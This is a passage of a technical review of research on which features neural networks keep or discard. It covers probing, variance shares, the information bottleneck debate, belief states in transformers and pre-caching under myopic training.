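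*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), the closest recent follow-up to the binary experiment, found similar results. It planted features that depend on whether an odd number of certain bits are on, and made them harder by adding bits. With two such features and at least 80,000 training examples, both MLPs and transformers learned to use the better one in every case. A harder test combined five easy features that were right 60% of the time with one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted nearly all the training data but mostly failed to use the perfect feature once it spanned ten bits or more. Unlimited new examples improved the MLP's accuracy but often made the transformer's worse. This difference can't be attributed to architecture alone, because the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and a different learning rate and regularisation.

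Both studies measured the networks' behaviour but did not probe their internal representations. They show that the crowding-out of reliable features depends on the amount of data, but they do not show whether the neglected feature could be decoded from those representations.

### A letter that carries no information

The string experiments by Ravichander and colleagues come closest to a pure test of whether a network keeps something useless. Their task is a simplified form of natural language inference. The premise and hypothesis are strings of up to 30 letters, all a or b, and the hypothesis follows if both strings begin with the same letter. The researchers then inserted the letter c at a random place after the first letter, following one of four rules. A BiLSTM with 200 hidden units got every answer right under each rule. The last column of the table shows how accurately a separate classifier,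 with one hidden layer, could tell from the encoder's final state whether a new string contained c. Guessing gives about 50%.

| Rule | Strings that contain c | What c reveals | Accuracy for c (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | a random half of all strings | nothing | 90.3 |
| Uncorrelated | premises that begin with a | the premise's first letter, but not the answer | 93.6 |
| Partial | premises and hypotheses that begin with a | the first letter of either string | 91.1 |
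| Full | both strings, whenever the hypothesis follows | the answer | 100.0 |

Only the data differ between the rows. Making c a complete substitute for the task raised the score by about ten points, but c was already highly decodable when it was pure noise. It was probably decodable then because the encoder reads every letter, so c changes its running state, and the training objective doesn't reward undoing that change as long as the final classifier ignores it. Ravichander and colleagues don't report results for an untrained BiLSTM on this task, so we can't tell whether training strengthened or weakened the trace of c.

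They did not delete c from the activations, but the perfect accuracy under the noise rule shows that the answers do not depend on whether c is present, at least for strings like those in the test set. If adding a c ever changed the answer, the network would get some strings with a randomly placed c wrong. This is stronger evidence than they had for tense, which never varied during training.

Ravichander and colleagues also trained encoders with 10, 50, 100, 200, 300 and 600 hidden units. Accuracy on the task stayed the same, but probes decoded c less accurately from the narrower encoders. Spare capacity therefore seems to be part of the reason an encoder keeps useless information, although a narrower encoder also gives the probe fewer numbers to work with. Making the probe larger, up to two layers of 1,000 units, did not reliably raise its accuracy, so too little probe capacity probably doesn't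 explain the drop.

Finally, they tried to remove the useless letter, c, through training. A second classifier was trained to detect c, and the encoder received a reversed gradient that pushed it to make this classifier fail. The classifier did fail under the noise rule, scoring between 39% and 49%. Yet a fresh classifier trained afterwards recovered c with 94.5% to 100% accuracy at every penalty strength, higher than the 90.3% without any attempt at removal. The encoder had apparently changed the form of the information so that one particular classifier could not detect it. Since the task does not need c, failure to remove a feature in this way is no evidence that a network needs it. The method did lower the fresh classifier's accuracy under some of the other rules, at some settings, and the size of the opposing classifier also mattered.

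### Two features used equally but represented unequally

Features that are present can still differ in how much of a representation they take up, and researchers often read a large share as a sign of importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested this by having networks report two features through separate outputs. The task required both features, and each had the same role once the network had computed it.

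In the basic experiment the input is a string of bits. Calling five of them A, W, X, Y and Z, the features are

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The hard feature is the parity of four bits, 1 if an odd number of them are on. For the values 1, 0, 1, 1 the sum is 3, so the parity is 1, and changing any one of the four bits changes the answer. The remaining inputs are noise. (In most runs, four input bits carried copies of A, so that both features involved four inputs. A single copy reduced the gap described below only slightly.)

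To measure how strongly a feature is represented, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann turned the usual probe around and predicted the activations from the feature, by linear regression. If h is the vector of activations for an input and ĥ is the prediction from the feature's value, the share of variance that the feature explains is

R² = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. They fitted the regression on one set of inputs and computed R² on another. A value of 1 would mean that the activations depend on nothing but this feature.

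The networks output both features perfectly on new inputs. But in the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%, according to a later discussion of the same experiments in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one.

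#### Does the first feature learned win?

Networks learn the easy feature first, which might explain its lead. To test this, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained some networks on parity alone until they had learned it, and only then added the easy feature. The image experiments had no such head start. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took the larger share. Training order therefore explains only part of the lead.

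A nonlinear feature can also take several forms, as in the two solutions of the three-bit task described earlier. One network has units for the sum of a and b and for whether both are on, while the other has one unit for a alone and one for b alone. The first network's hidden values are the same for a alone as for b alone, and the second's are the same when both bits are off as when both are on, so neither set of values can be computed from the other, even though the networks give the same answers. A large network can contain pieces of several such solutions, and a regression on the final parity misses most of them.

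Lampinen, Chan and Hermann therefore also predicted the activations from the full four-bit pattern, which can take 16 values. For networks that had learned both features together, the easy feature still led by a wide margin. For networks that had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature led slightly. Explaining the gap therefore requires both the training regime and the features themselves, which belong to the data.

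### What changes the gap

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann then varied many other factors in MLPs. Dropout, in the table, means randomly switching off units during training.

| Type of factor | Change | Effect on the easy feature's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | smaller weights | somewhat larger |
| Architecture | more layers | larger |
| Architecture | more units per layer | little change |
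| Architecture | residual connections | similar |
| Architecture | tanh in place of leaky ReLU | somewhat smaller |
| Training | different optimisers, no dropout | similar |
| Training | SGD or AdaGrad with dropout | remains |
| Training | Adam and most others with moderate or high dropout | vanishes or reverses, but only at the end of training |
| Data | feature present in 10% of inputs rather than 50% | the rarer feature takes a smaller share |

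Width had little effect here on the relative size of two features that the network needs, but it clearly affected the survival of the useless letter in the string experiments. These results are compatible because they measure different things. The choice of optimiser matters only in combination with dropout, so only a crossed design can reveal its effect.

In transformers, the ranking of features by their share of the variance can depend on where in the network one measures it. Transformers that read a string of letters and reported eight features of it, one after another, also gave simpler features a larger share just before the output. Features reported earlier took more variance than those reported later. In the encoder, the part of the transformer that reads the input, features that involved more letters generally took more variance. In transformers that classified strings of brackets,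 the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, had the largest share near the output, while the maximum nesting depth had the largest share in the encoder.

In image tasks, networks that had to report colour, texture and shape together learned colour first. Colour also took the most variance in convolutional networks without residual connections, but the pattern reversed in ResNets, where shape took the most variance despite being the slowest feature to learn. Residual connections may be responsible, but the two designs differ in other ways, and adding residual connections to MLPs did not cause a reversal. The data also mattered. When two irrelevant objects appeared beside the one to be classified, colour and texture took more variance than shape in ResNets too. The order in which features are learned and how easy they are to learn are useful predictors of how strongly a network represents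 them, but both have exceptions.

### Why strength is a poor guide to use

A feature can explain most of the variance in a layer without affecting the output, as a made-up layer of three units shows. The first unit is 3 or −3 according to the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1 according to the hard one. The third copies an irrelevant bit as 5 or −5 and has no output weight. If the three vary independently, their variances are 9, 1 and 25, so the irrelevant bit explains 71% of the total variance, the easy feature 26% and the hard one 3%. But the outputs depend only on the signs of the first two units and are always right, so the network uses the hard feature despite its small share of the variance.

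In this example, reversing the easy answer requires moving the first unit by more than 3, while reversing the hard one requires moving the second by only a little more than 1. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found the same pattern in one of their trained MLPs. For each feature, they used the regression to predict the activations with the feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of the difference to the activations for each test input. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input. It changed no answers about the other feature, except when the change along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. Smaller changes were enough to reverse the answers about the hard feature. The network therefore used both representations, even though their shares of the variance were very different. None of the image, binary or string experiments above altered activations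 in this way, and Lampinen, Chan and Hermann did so only for this MLP. For their transformers and image networks, the shares of variance therefore don't directly show whether the network uses a representation.

Common analysis tools can miss features that account for little of the variance in a network's activations. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann kept only the top two directions of an MLP's last hidden layer, the network's accuracy on the easy feature remained perfect, but its accuracy on parity fell to chance. Parity accuracy rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar weakness, because they are trained to minimise squared error in reconstructing activations, and a low-variance feature contributes little to that error.

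Comparisons between networks can also mislead. A common method measures how differently a network represents each pair of inputs, repeats this for a second network, and correlates the two sets of measurements. By this measure, Hermann and Lampinen found an average similarity of 0.62 between two networks trained on shape and 0.41 between two trained on texture, the harder task. Two untrained networks also scored 0.62. In the later work, two MLPs that both computed parities could score as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute different things.

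The last hidden layer of these MLPs has 64 units but feeds only two outputs, so at least 62 of its 64 dimensions cannot affect either answer. Lampinen and colleagues point out that giving every direction equal weight, regardless of variance, would give a great deal of weight to noise. They also doubt that interventions alone are enough. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools that favour high variance, so a successful intervention confirms the feature they found without showing that they found them all. A strong intervention on one feature may also hide the contribution of another. Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every intermediate value matters to the result, but an ordinary probe can read none of them. The method is too slow for many practical purposes, and nobody claims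 that networks learn anything like it, but it shows that a system can, in principle, use information without representing it readably.

A difference in how strongly a network represents two features can affect what is learned from its activations, even when it doesn't affect the network's own answers. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann took MLPs that had mastered both features and trained new classifiers on their activations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on the features about equally when both were weak predictors, but relied more on the easy one when both were strong predictors.

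## When networks discard irrelevant information

The networks in the planted-feature experiments usually kept some trace of the information they did not need. According to an influential theory, training should remove it. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) argued that a network quickly learns to predict its labels and then spends most of its training discarding everything else about its inputs. They attributed this to randomness in the training procedure. Saxe and colleagues (2018) replied in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* that the apparent discarding came mainly from the activation function. This was an early dispute over whether architecture or training determines what a network retains.

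### The information bottleneck

The theory describes a layer by two quantities. The mutual information I(X;T) is the number of bits by which knowing the layer's activations, T, reduces uncertainty about the input, X. I(T;Y) is the same quantity for the correct answer, Y. In the three-bit network described earlier, the input holds 3 bits and the answer 1 bit. The hidden units encode the sum a + b (1.5 bits) and the irrelevant c (1 bit), so I(X;T) is 2.5 bits and I(T;Y) is 1 bit. Removing h₃ would lower I(X;T) to 1.5 bits without affecting I(T;Y).

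According to the theory, the best layer minimises

I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

where β is the value of a bit about the answer relative to the cost of a bit about the input. Removing h₃ improves this score whatever β is.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small, fully connected networks to label patterns of 12 binary inputs. The 4,096 possible patterns fall into 64 groups, and the label depends only on the group, so much of the input is irrelevant. The networks trained on random samples of 3% to 85% of the patterns. Their units used tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate mutual information, the researchers sorted each unit's activations into 30 equal bins. Across 50 networks with different starting weights, information about the label rose during the first few hundred passes through the data. Information about the input then fell for thousands of passes, although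 the loss did not penalise keeping it.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's explanation relies on stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Early in training, most batches give similar gradients. After about 350 passes through the training data, the differences between the batches' gradients were larger than the average gradient, so the weights began to wander at random among settings that fitted the labels. They argued that this wandering produces layers that keep as little information about the input as possible while still fitting the labels.

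### Saturation and bins

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training. They also trained both kinds of network with full-batch gradient descent, which has no random batches because it uses every example at every step. The tanh networks compressed their inputs under both training methods and the ReLU networks under neither, so compression depended on the activation function, and the randomness of the batches had little effect.

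This happens because tanh flattens out, or saturates, for large inputs. Suppose a unit with a weight of 1 receives 0.2 on one example and 0.3 on another. Its activations are 0.197 and 0.291, which fall into different bins. If training raises the weight to 10, the activations become 0.964 and 0.995, which both fall into the top bin. The two inputs then become indistinguishable in the calculation, although a later layer or a probe could still separate them. A ReLU unit with a weight of 10 would output 2 and 3, and its activations would keep spreading out as the weight grew.

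The bins are not part of the network, but without them, or some assumed noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and a deterministic layer is generally infinite. Saxe and colleagues emphasized this point more in the 2019 journal version of the paper, and attributed the original findings to the assumptions needed to get a finite value.

They also objected to the theoretical argument. Random wandering makes the final weights hard to predict from one training run to the next, but that does not mean the input is hard to recover from the activations of any one trained network.

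This evidence seems to rule out batch noise as the main cause of compression in these networks. But the activation function's effect depends on how training changes the weights. A tanh network starts with small weights and compresses only when training makes them large enough to saturate its units.

### Inputs known to be irrelevant

Saxe and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on unneeded features. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the target and 70 had no effect on it, and calculated the information about each group separately. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the 30 relevant ones increased. The total did not fall, so the usual measurement of total information would not have shown the change.

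So training did discard irrelevant information, though not in a separate phase. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training image networks made irrelevant features harder to decode. The result also suggests why some irrelevant information remains. When irrelevant inputs affect the output, they cause errors, and the gradient reduces their influence. But in a linear network, the gradient does not act on directions that the output weights map to zero, so irrelevant information there can remain unless something else, such as a penalty on squared weights, removes it.

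Later work did not settle the general dispute. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says that Gabrié and colleagues found compression even with ReLU when the task included irrelevant information, and that a 2023 analysis found both phases in VGG16, a standard image network. A review, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), called the results for supervised networks inconsistent. *Learning in PINNs* (2024) cites evidence that measured compression comes from activations clustering, and says many studies found no causal link between compression and accuracy on new data. According to *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023), it was still unclear how much of the effect came from poor estimators, the activation function or other details.

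Much of this disagreement is about how to measure all the information in a layer at once. Testing for one known variable is easier, because an experimenter can train a probe to detect the variable and then delete that variable from the layer's representation.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Sequences are useful here because a piece of the past can matter for a while and then stop mattering. A hidden Markov model is a simple way to generate them. The model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the tokens can do no better than keep a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. After a token x, the update is

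new belief = ηT(x) / sum of the entries of ηT(x)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. Each entry of the matrix T(x) is the probability of emitting x while moving from one particular state to another.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. If an observer starts without knowing the position in the cycle, the token after 0 1 must be the random bit, while the token after 1 0 is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both histories give a 50% chance of 0, so distinguishing them doesn't help predict the next token. It does help predict the token after that. If the next token is 0, the one following it must be 0 after 0 1 0 and 1 after 1 0 0.

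Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token of such processes and used linear regression to recover the belief states from the residual stream. In Mess3, a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional final residual stream. It emerged gradually during training and disappeared when Shai and colleagues shuffled the pairing of belief states with inputs.

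Another process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented distinctions that were not needed to predict the next token. The regression succeeded only with the activations of all layers together. The final layer, from which the network computes its next-token scores, did not represent the belief states well.

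A recurrent network provably cannot make the best possible next-token predictions unless its state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that something similar holds across the layers of a transformer. A transformer could omit the distinction at one position and compute it later from the earlier tokens, so the presence of the distinction needs another explanation, such as the pre-caching discussed in the next section. The task does not require a linear representation either, since a hand-built transformer solves the three-bit process without one. Shai and colleagues did not alter the belief states inside the network, so their results show only that the belief states can be decoded.

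The theory also gives only the minimum that a predictor needs, which is the belief states of the smallest model that generates the sequence. A good predictor may hold more. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) describes an eight-state representation that predicts as well as a four-state one but holds more information about the past (1.74 against 1.34). A test of predictive quality cannot detect this extra information.

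### A coin that stops mattering

In 2026 a researcher posted a small experiment on an online forum that tested whether a toy transformer discards information it no longer needs for prediction. The training sequences came from a hidden Markov model with an added "coin", a random outcome that affected the hidden state for a while and then became irrelevant to prediction. The researcher expected the transformer to drop the outcome at that point, but the outcome could still be decoded from the residual stream long afterwards.

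The author then deleted the direction separating the average activations for the two outcomes. While the coin still mattered, this raised the loss sharply, so the method could remove information that the network was using. Once the coin had stopped mattering, the deletion had no effect on predictive accuracy, so the network was no longer using the old outcome.

Narrowing the residual stream was not enough to make the transformer discard the coin's outcome. But when the author trained transformers on sequences with many coins, the narrower ones lost the oldest outcomes first. The author concluded that a transformer discards useless information only under enough pressure on its capacity, starting with the oldest.

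This is one author's small study, so it is suggestive at best. The conclusion about age is also weaker than it sounds, because all the competing coins had stopped mattering, which left age as the obvious difference between them. A better test would check whether a narrow network loses an old coin that still matters or a recent one that does not.

### Rereading and carrying

The author attributes the failure of narrowing to the transformer architecture. Attention at a late position has access to earlier positions, including those where the coin had an effect, so the network can recover the outcome without holding it continuously. A recurrent network has to carry everything in its running state and cannot recover what it drops, so a useless coin would take up room that useful information could occupy. If this is right, narrowing a recurrent network should remove the coin sooner. Narrower BiLSTMs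 do encode less of a useless letter, which fits this prediction, though that was a different task.

Rereading explains how the coin could survive in a narrow stream, but not why attention still retrieves it when it no longer matters. Weight sharing is one possible reason, since the same attention weights are also used at positions where the coin is useful.

There is good theoretical evidence that a recurrent network can need much greater width to carry information forward. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, compared attention with state-space models, a modern family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba. They proved that one class of state-space models needs exponentially greater width than attention to reach the same error rate in a regression task where the network must find the relevant earlier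 input by its content. The result concerns information the task needs. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) leaves open whether a fixed-size state also changes which concepts a model represents.

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs on the same three processes. One was Mess3. The other two cannot be generated by any hidden Markov model with finitely many states, though each has a compact description of another mathematical kind. Both architectures learned essentially the same arrangement of belief states. The similarities between pairs of recovered beliefs matched the theoretical ones with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00, while untrained networks gave poor fits. For these processes, what a network needs to represent seems to depend much more on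 the data than on whether it uses attention or recurrence.

That doesn't show that the two architectures hold the same surplus. A regression from activations to belief states ignores anything in the activations that doesn't help predict the beliefs, so it would work equally well with or without a leftover coin. Riechers and colleagues did find that the activations fitted poorly to an alternative model whose state is the last three tokens. The networks therefore did not hold a full linear record of each three-token combination, but the individual tokens might still have been decodable.

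Repeating the coin experiment with an LSTM or a state-space model would be a more direct test, and the forum author proposes using a state-space model. Two findings about Mamba would complicate it. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that a token's influence decays exponentially with distance, so information about an old coin might fade whether or not it still mattered. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) recovered intermediate results in order-of-operations problems much better from Mamba-2's recurrent state than from its residual stream (scores of 0.795 and 0.460), so an experimenter who probed only the residual stream could wrongly conclude that the network had discarded the coin.

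Architecture also affects how a transformer arrives at its beliefs. Belief updates happen one token at a time, each building on the last, whereas an attention head adds up separate contributions from all the earlier positions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) derived the pattern this sum should produce for Mess3. They found approximately that pattern after the attention layer of a one-layer transformer. The MLP then turned it into the correct belief states. The intermediate pattern is a different fractal from the one the belief states form, and the data don't require it. An experimenter who probed only that stage could mistake a by-product of attention for something the task requires.

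In one of their settings, the attention weight was multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, so a token ten steps further away received about 0.3% as much weight. The rate follows from how quickly past states of that process stop affecting later ones. If something similar happened in the coin experiment, older coins would already have left weaker traces before narrowing, and narrowing might simply have removed the weakest.

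### The same encoder with different objectives

Architecture and capacity cannot explain every case of discarding. Pendharkar's study used one encoder architecture throughout but varied the patch described earlier. The patch was either relevant or irrelevant to the reward, and either controllable, meaning that the agent's action changed it, or uncontrollable. The table shows probe accuracy in per cent for three of the objectives, with chance at 50%.

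| Patch | Reconstruct the image | Predict own next state | Predict own next state, with reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, relevant | 100 | 51 | 100 |
| Controllable, irrelevant | 100 | 51 | 51 |
| Uncontrollable, irrelevant | 100 | 52 | 52 |
| Uncontrollable, relevant | 100 | 52 | 100 |

An encoder trained with reconstruction keeps everything because every pixel affects the loss. When trained with the reward signal, it keeps only what the reward depends on, even though its 128 dimensions have room for one more bit. Pendharkar reports that rewards on 2% of the training steps raised accuracy for the uncontrollable, relevant patch to 77%, and rewards on 5% raised it to 100%.

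Self-prediction plausibly explains this clean removal. If the encoder's state included a patch that changed at random, its next state would be harder to predict and the loss would rise. An ordinary classification loss has no such term, so it does not penalize information that the output does not depend on. In a second environment, the self-predicting encoder kept the patch perfectly when its value never changed between steps, but probe accuracy averaged only 61% when the value was random. The patch was equally relevant in both conditions, so the difference came from its predictability.

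The capacity sweep partly supports this account. Widening the self-predicting encoder barely helped it keep the relevant patch. With the reward signal, accuracy stayed at 100% up to 512 dimensions and fell to 91% at 1,024, which Pendharkar attributes to too little training at that size. But the sweep covered only the uncontrollable, relevant patch, so it does not show whether a wider encoder trained with rewards would keep irrelevant patches.

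## Features computed at one position for use at another

Shai and colleagues' transformers distinguished between histories that lead to the same next-token prediction, even though next-token training scores each position only on the token that follows it. Training adds up the losses at all positions, and attention lets later positions read what earlier ones have computed. A feature that doesn't help the prediction at position 5 can therefore lower the loss at position 9, and training may strengthen it for that reason. This is called pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues distinguish it from circuit sharing, described earlier, in which features spread through shared weights. In both cases the feature is unnecessary for the prediction at position 5, even if it is necessary for the task as a whole.

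### Three routes for the training signal

A made-up network with one weight, w, and two positions shows how this works. The inputs are 1 and 2, so the activations are h₁ = w and h₂ = 2w. At the first position, the output is h₁ and the correct answer is 1. At the second position, attention adds the earlier activation, so the output is h₁ + h₂, and the correct answer is 5. The loss at each position is half the squared error.

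Suppose w starts at 1. The first output is 1, which is correct, so the first loss gives no reason to change w. The second output is 3, which is 2 too low. Raising w would increase it through h₁ and, twice as fast, through h₂. The gradient of the second loss is therefore −2 through h₁ and −4 through h₂, and training raises w. This pushes h₁ above 1, although 1 was exactly right for its own position. Training ends at w = 1.6, where the first loss has risen from 0 to 0.18 and the second has fallen from 2 to 0.02. (Real transformers may face the same conflict: Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, lowered the loss of language models by giving storage and prediction separate streams.)

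Rofin and colleagues define this split for any transformer by using a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a value as a constant when calculating gradients. Choose a layer and a position i, and call the residual stream there r. Let Lⱼ be the loss at position j, and let Sⱼ be the same loss with a stop-gradient on r. The two losses are equal, but the gradient of Sⱼ leaves out every path that runs through r. The difference between the two gradients is therefore the part that does run through r. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights, the three parts are

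direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Sᵢ

pre-cached = sum over all j after i of (∇Lⱼ − ∇Sⱼ)

shared = sum over all j of ∇Sⱼ

Attention carries information only to later positions, so r cannot affect the losses at positions before i, and the second line leaves them out. Adding the three lines cancels the S terms and leaves the sum of all the ∇Lⱼ, which is the full gradient. In the example, with h₁ as r, the direct part is 0, the pre-cached part is −2 and the shared part is −4.

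The shared part is the remainder, which covers every path that avoids r, including paths from position i's own loss through earlier positions. These paths can change r only by adjusting weights that also help compute r.

### Storing a value for later

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations for why later positions find useful information at earlier ones. According to the pre-caching hypothesis, a network computes some features at a position only because later positions will need them. According to the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the current prediction are also the ones that help later, so the network computes nothing extra for later positions.

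They separated the two with myopic training, which blocks the gradient from each loss to the activations at earlier positions. Later positions can still read those activations, but training no longer adjusts them to reduce the loss at later positions. This removes the pre-cached part of the gradient at every position.

A network is myopic if, with the activations at earlier positions held fixed, no other weights would give better immediate predictions. The cost of this restriction is the myopia gap:

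myopia gap = lowest loss of any myopic network − lowest loss of any network

In the two-position example, myopic training ends at w = 1.57 instead of 1.6, and the total loss is 0.204 instead of 0.200. The gap is small because the shared weight raises h₁ even under myopic training. The size of the gap depends on both the architecture and the data. A small gap doesn't prove that a particular network does no pre-caching, because a normally trained network might give up a good deal of accuracy at the current position for only slightly more accuracy at later ones.

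#### The sine task

Wu and colleagues then built a task in which pre-caching should help a great deal. At each position n of a 64-step sequence, the network receives a random number xₙ from a standard normal distribution and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It must output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

When the switch is off, the answer at position n is the current number, xₙ. When it is on, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x. The value sin(10xₙ) is therefore never part of the answer at position n, but it may be needed to compute the answer at any of the next ten positions.

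A two-layer transformer could do this in two ways:

- **With pre-caching:** the first layer computes sin(10xₙ) at every position, and attention in the second layer adds up the previous ten sines.
- **By brute force:** the first layer computes nothing, and the second layer reads the ten raw numbers and has to work out the whole sum at once.

Brute force is much harder because a single layer must compute a wavy function of ten variables. Attention can't simplify this by adding the raw numbers first, because the sine of a sum generally differs from the sum of the sines.

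Wu and colleagues trained the same small architecture normally and myopically on 30 million sequences for each value of p. Only a fraction p of the positions require the sum, so the table shows the loss divided by p to make the rows comparable. Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26 at those positions.

| p | Myopic training | Normal training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
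| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

The myopic networks did little better than always answering zero, and no better at p = 1. The architecture and data were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the training regime. It is only an estimate of the myopia gap, because Wu and colleagues proved that myopic training reaches a myopic solution under conditions, including a convex loss, that neural networks generally don't satisfy. The gap might also shrink in a deeper network, which would have more layers to compute the sines after reading the raw numbers.

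The most striking result is in the first row, where p = 0.01. Each of the next ten switches is off with probability 0.99, so the chance that none of them requires a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The switches are independent, so nothing at position n indicates whether the sine will be needed, but the network computes it anyway. Training averages over all 30 million sequences, and about 19 million positions in them require the sum. A rarely used feature can therefore still reduce the training loss consistently, and here computing it seems to have barely worsened the current prediction.

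#### Where the sines appear

Linear probes support this account. Before the first layer, the activations at position n correlate only with xₙ. After the first layer, a probe can decode sin(10xₙ) but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, it can decode the earlier sines too. The probe could not have computed sin(10xₙ) from the raw input, because the linear correlation between x and sin(10x) is below 10⁻²⁰. The result therefore passes the raw-input check that Li and colleagues proposed.

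After the second layer, the previous ten sines all lie along a single direction, which holds their sum. The current sine and many of the raw numbers remain in other directions, which the output weights ignore. No attention layer follows, so no later position can read the current sine from there, and the correct answer at its own position doesn't depend on it. So the current sine at a given position is probably used after the first layer and left over after the second. Wu and colleagues did not delete the sines to confirm this. They infer that the network uses them from the pattern of probe results and the failure of myopic training.

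#### Calculating on blank positions

They also tested pre-caching on multiplication. The network read the digits of each number in reverse, followed by zeros as padding, so 73 padded to four digits became "3 7 0 0". The padding adds no information, but it gives the network more positions at which to calculate before it outputs the answer.

Wu and colleagues trained networks on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten. With the longer padding, the normally trained network did better and the myopic one did substantially worse. One would expect this difference if normal training puts calculations on the padding positions for later use, because those calculations don't help predict the next zero. They suggest the myopic network got worse because the longer input makes it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

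### Crossing pre-caching with weight sharing

Myopic training removes pre-caching but leaves circuit sharing in place, so it cannot show on its own where every unneeded feature comes from. Rofin and colleagues removed each route separately and then both together. To remove circuit sharing, they gave early and late positions separate weights.

Their two toy tasks use three different tokens. In both tasks the first ten tokens are random and the next ten depend on them. In Majority, the later tokens are drawn from the most common of the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, they are drawn from the tokens that most often followed A. Suppose a sequence begins

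A B C A B A C B A B

A and B each appear four times, so Majority continues with a random mixture of A and B. The tokens that follow A are B, B, C and B, so Conditioned Majority continues with only B.

Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from ten random seeds, with the switch to separate weights at the tenth position. They then probed the residual stream after the first layer for "the most common token so far" in Majority and "the preceding token is A" in Conditioned Majority. Neither feature is needed at the first nine positions, where the next token is random. The table shows which routes remain in each cell and how accurately the networks predicted the first non-random token.

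| Training | Weights | Routes left for an unneeded feature | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Shared | Pre-caching and circuit sharing | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Normal | Separate | Pre-caching | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | Shared | Circuit sharing | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic | Separate | Neither | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The two-position network has the same four cells. At the first step, the gradient on the weight that computes h₁ is −6 with both routes, −2 with pre-caching alone, −4 with circuit sharing alone and 0 with neither.

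In both tasks, probes at the early positions did worst on the networks in the bottom row, which had neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing. Restoring either one made the feature easier to decode. For Conditioned Majority, probes did better on the networks with normal training and separate weights than on the fully normal ones.

The early weights in the bottom row learn only from random tokens, which no feature can help predict. That row is close to an untrained baseline, so anything the probes decode there probably comes from the input and the starting weights.

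#### Why myopic networks fail the second task

To solve Conditioned Majority, the first layer has to mark every token that comes after an A, and the second layer has to count the marked tokens. But a mark at position 4 doesn't help predict the random token at position 5. The training signal for making the mark comes only from the loss at later positions, and myopic training blocks that signal.

Circuit sharing cannot replace the missing signal because it spreads a feature from positions where the feature is immediately useful, and in the two-step solution the mark is not immediately useful at any position. Separate weights do no harm under normal training because the gradient from the later loss can still reach the early weights. The myopic networks' 76% accuracy is well above guessing, presumably because the overall counts are a rough guide to which token most often followed A.

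Sharing weights nevertheless made the preceding token somewhat easier to decode in the myopic networks, possibly because recent tokens help predict the next one in the second half of the sequence. Attending to them there immediately improves prediction, and the shared weights would make the network attend to them in the first half too.

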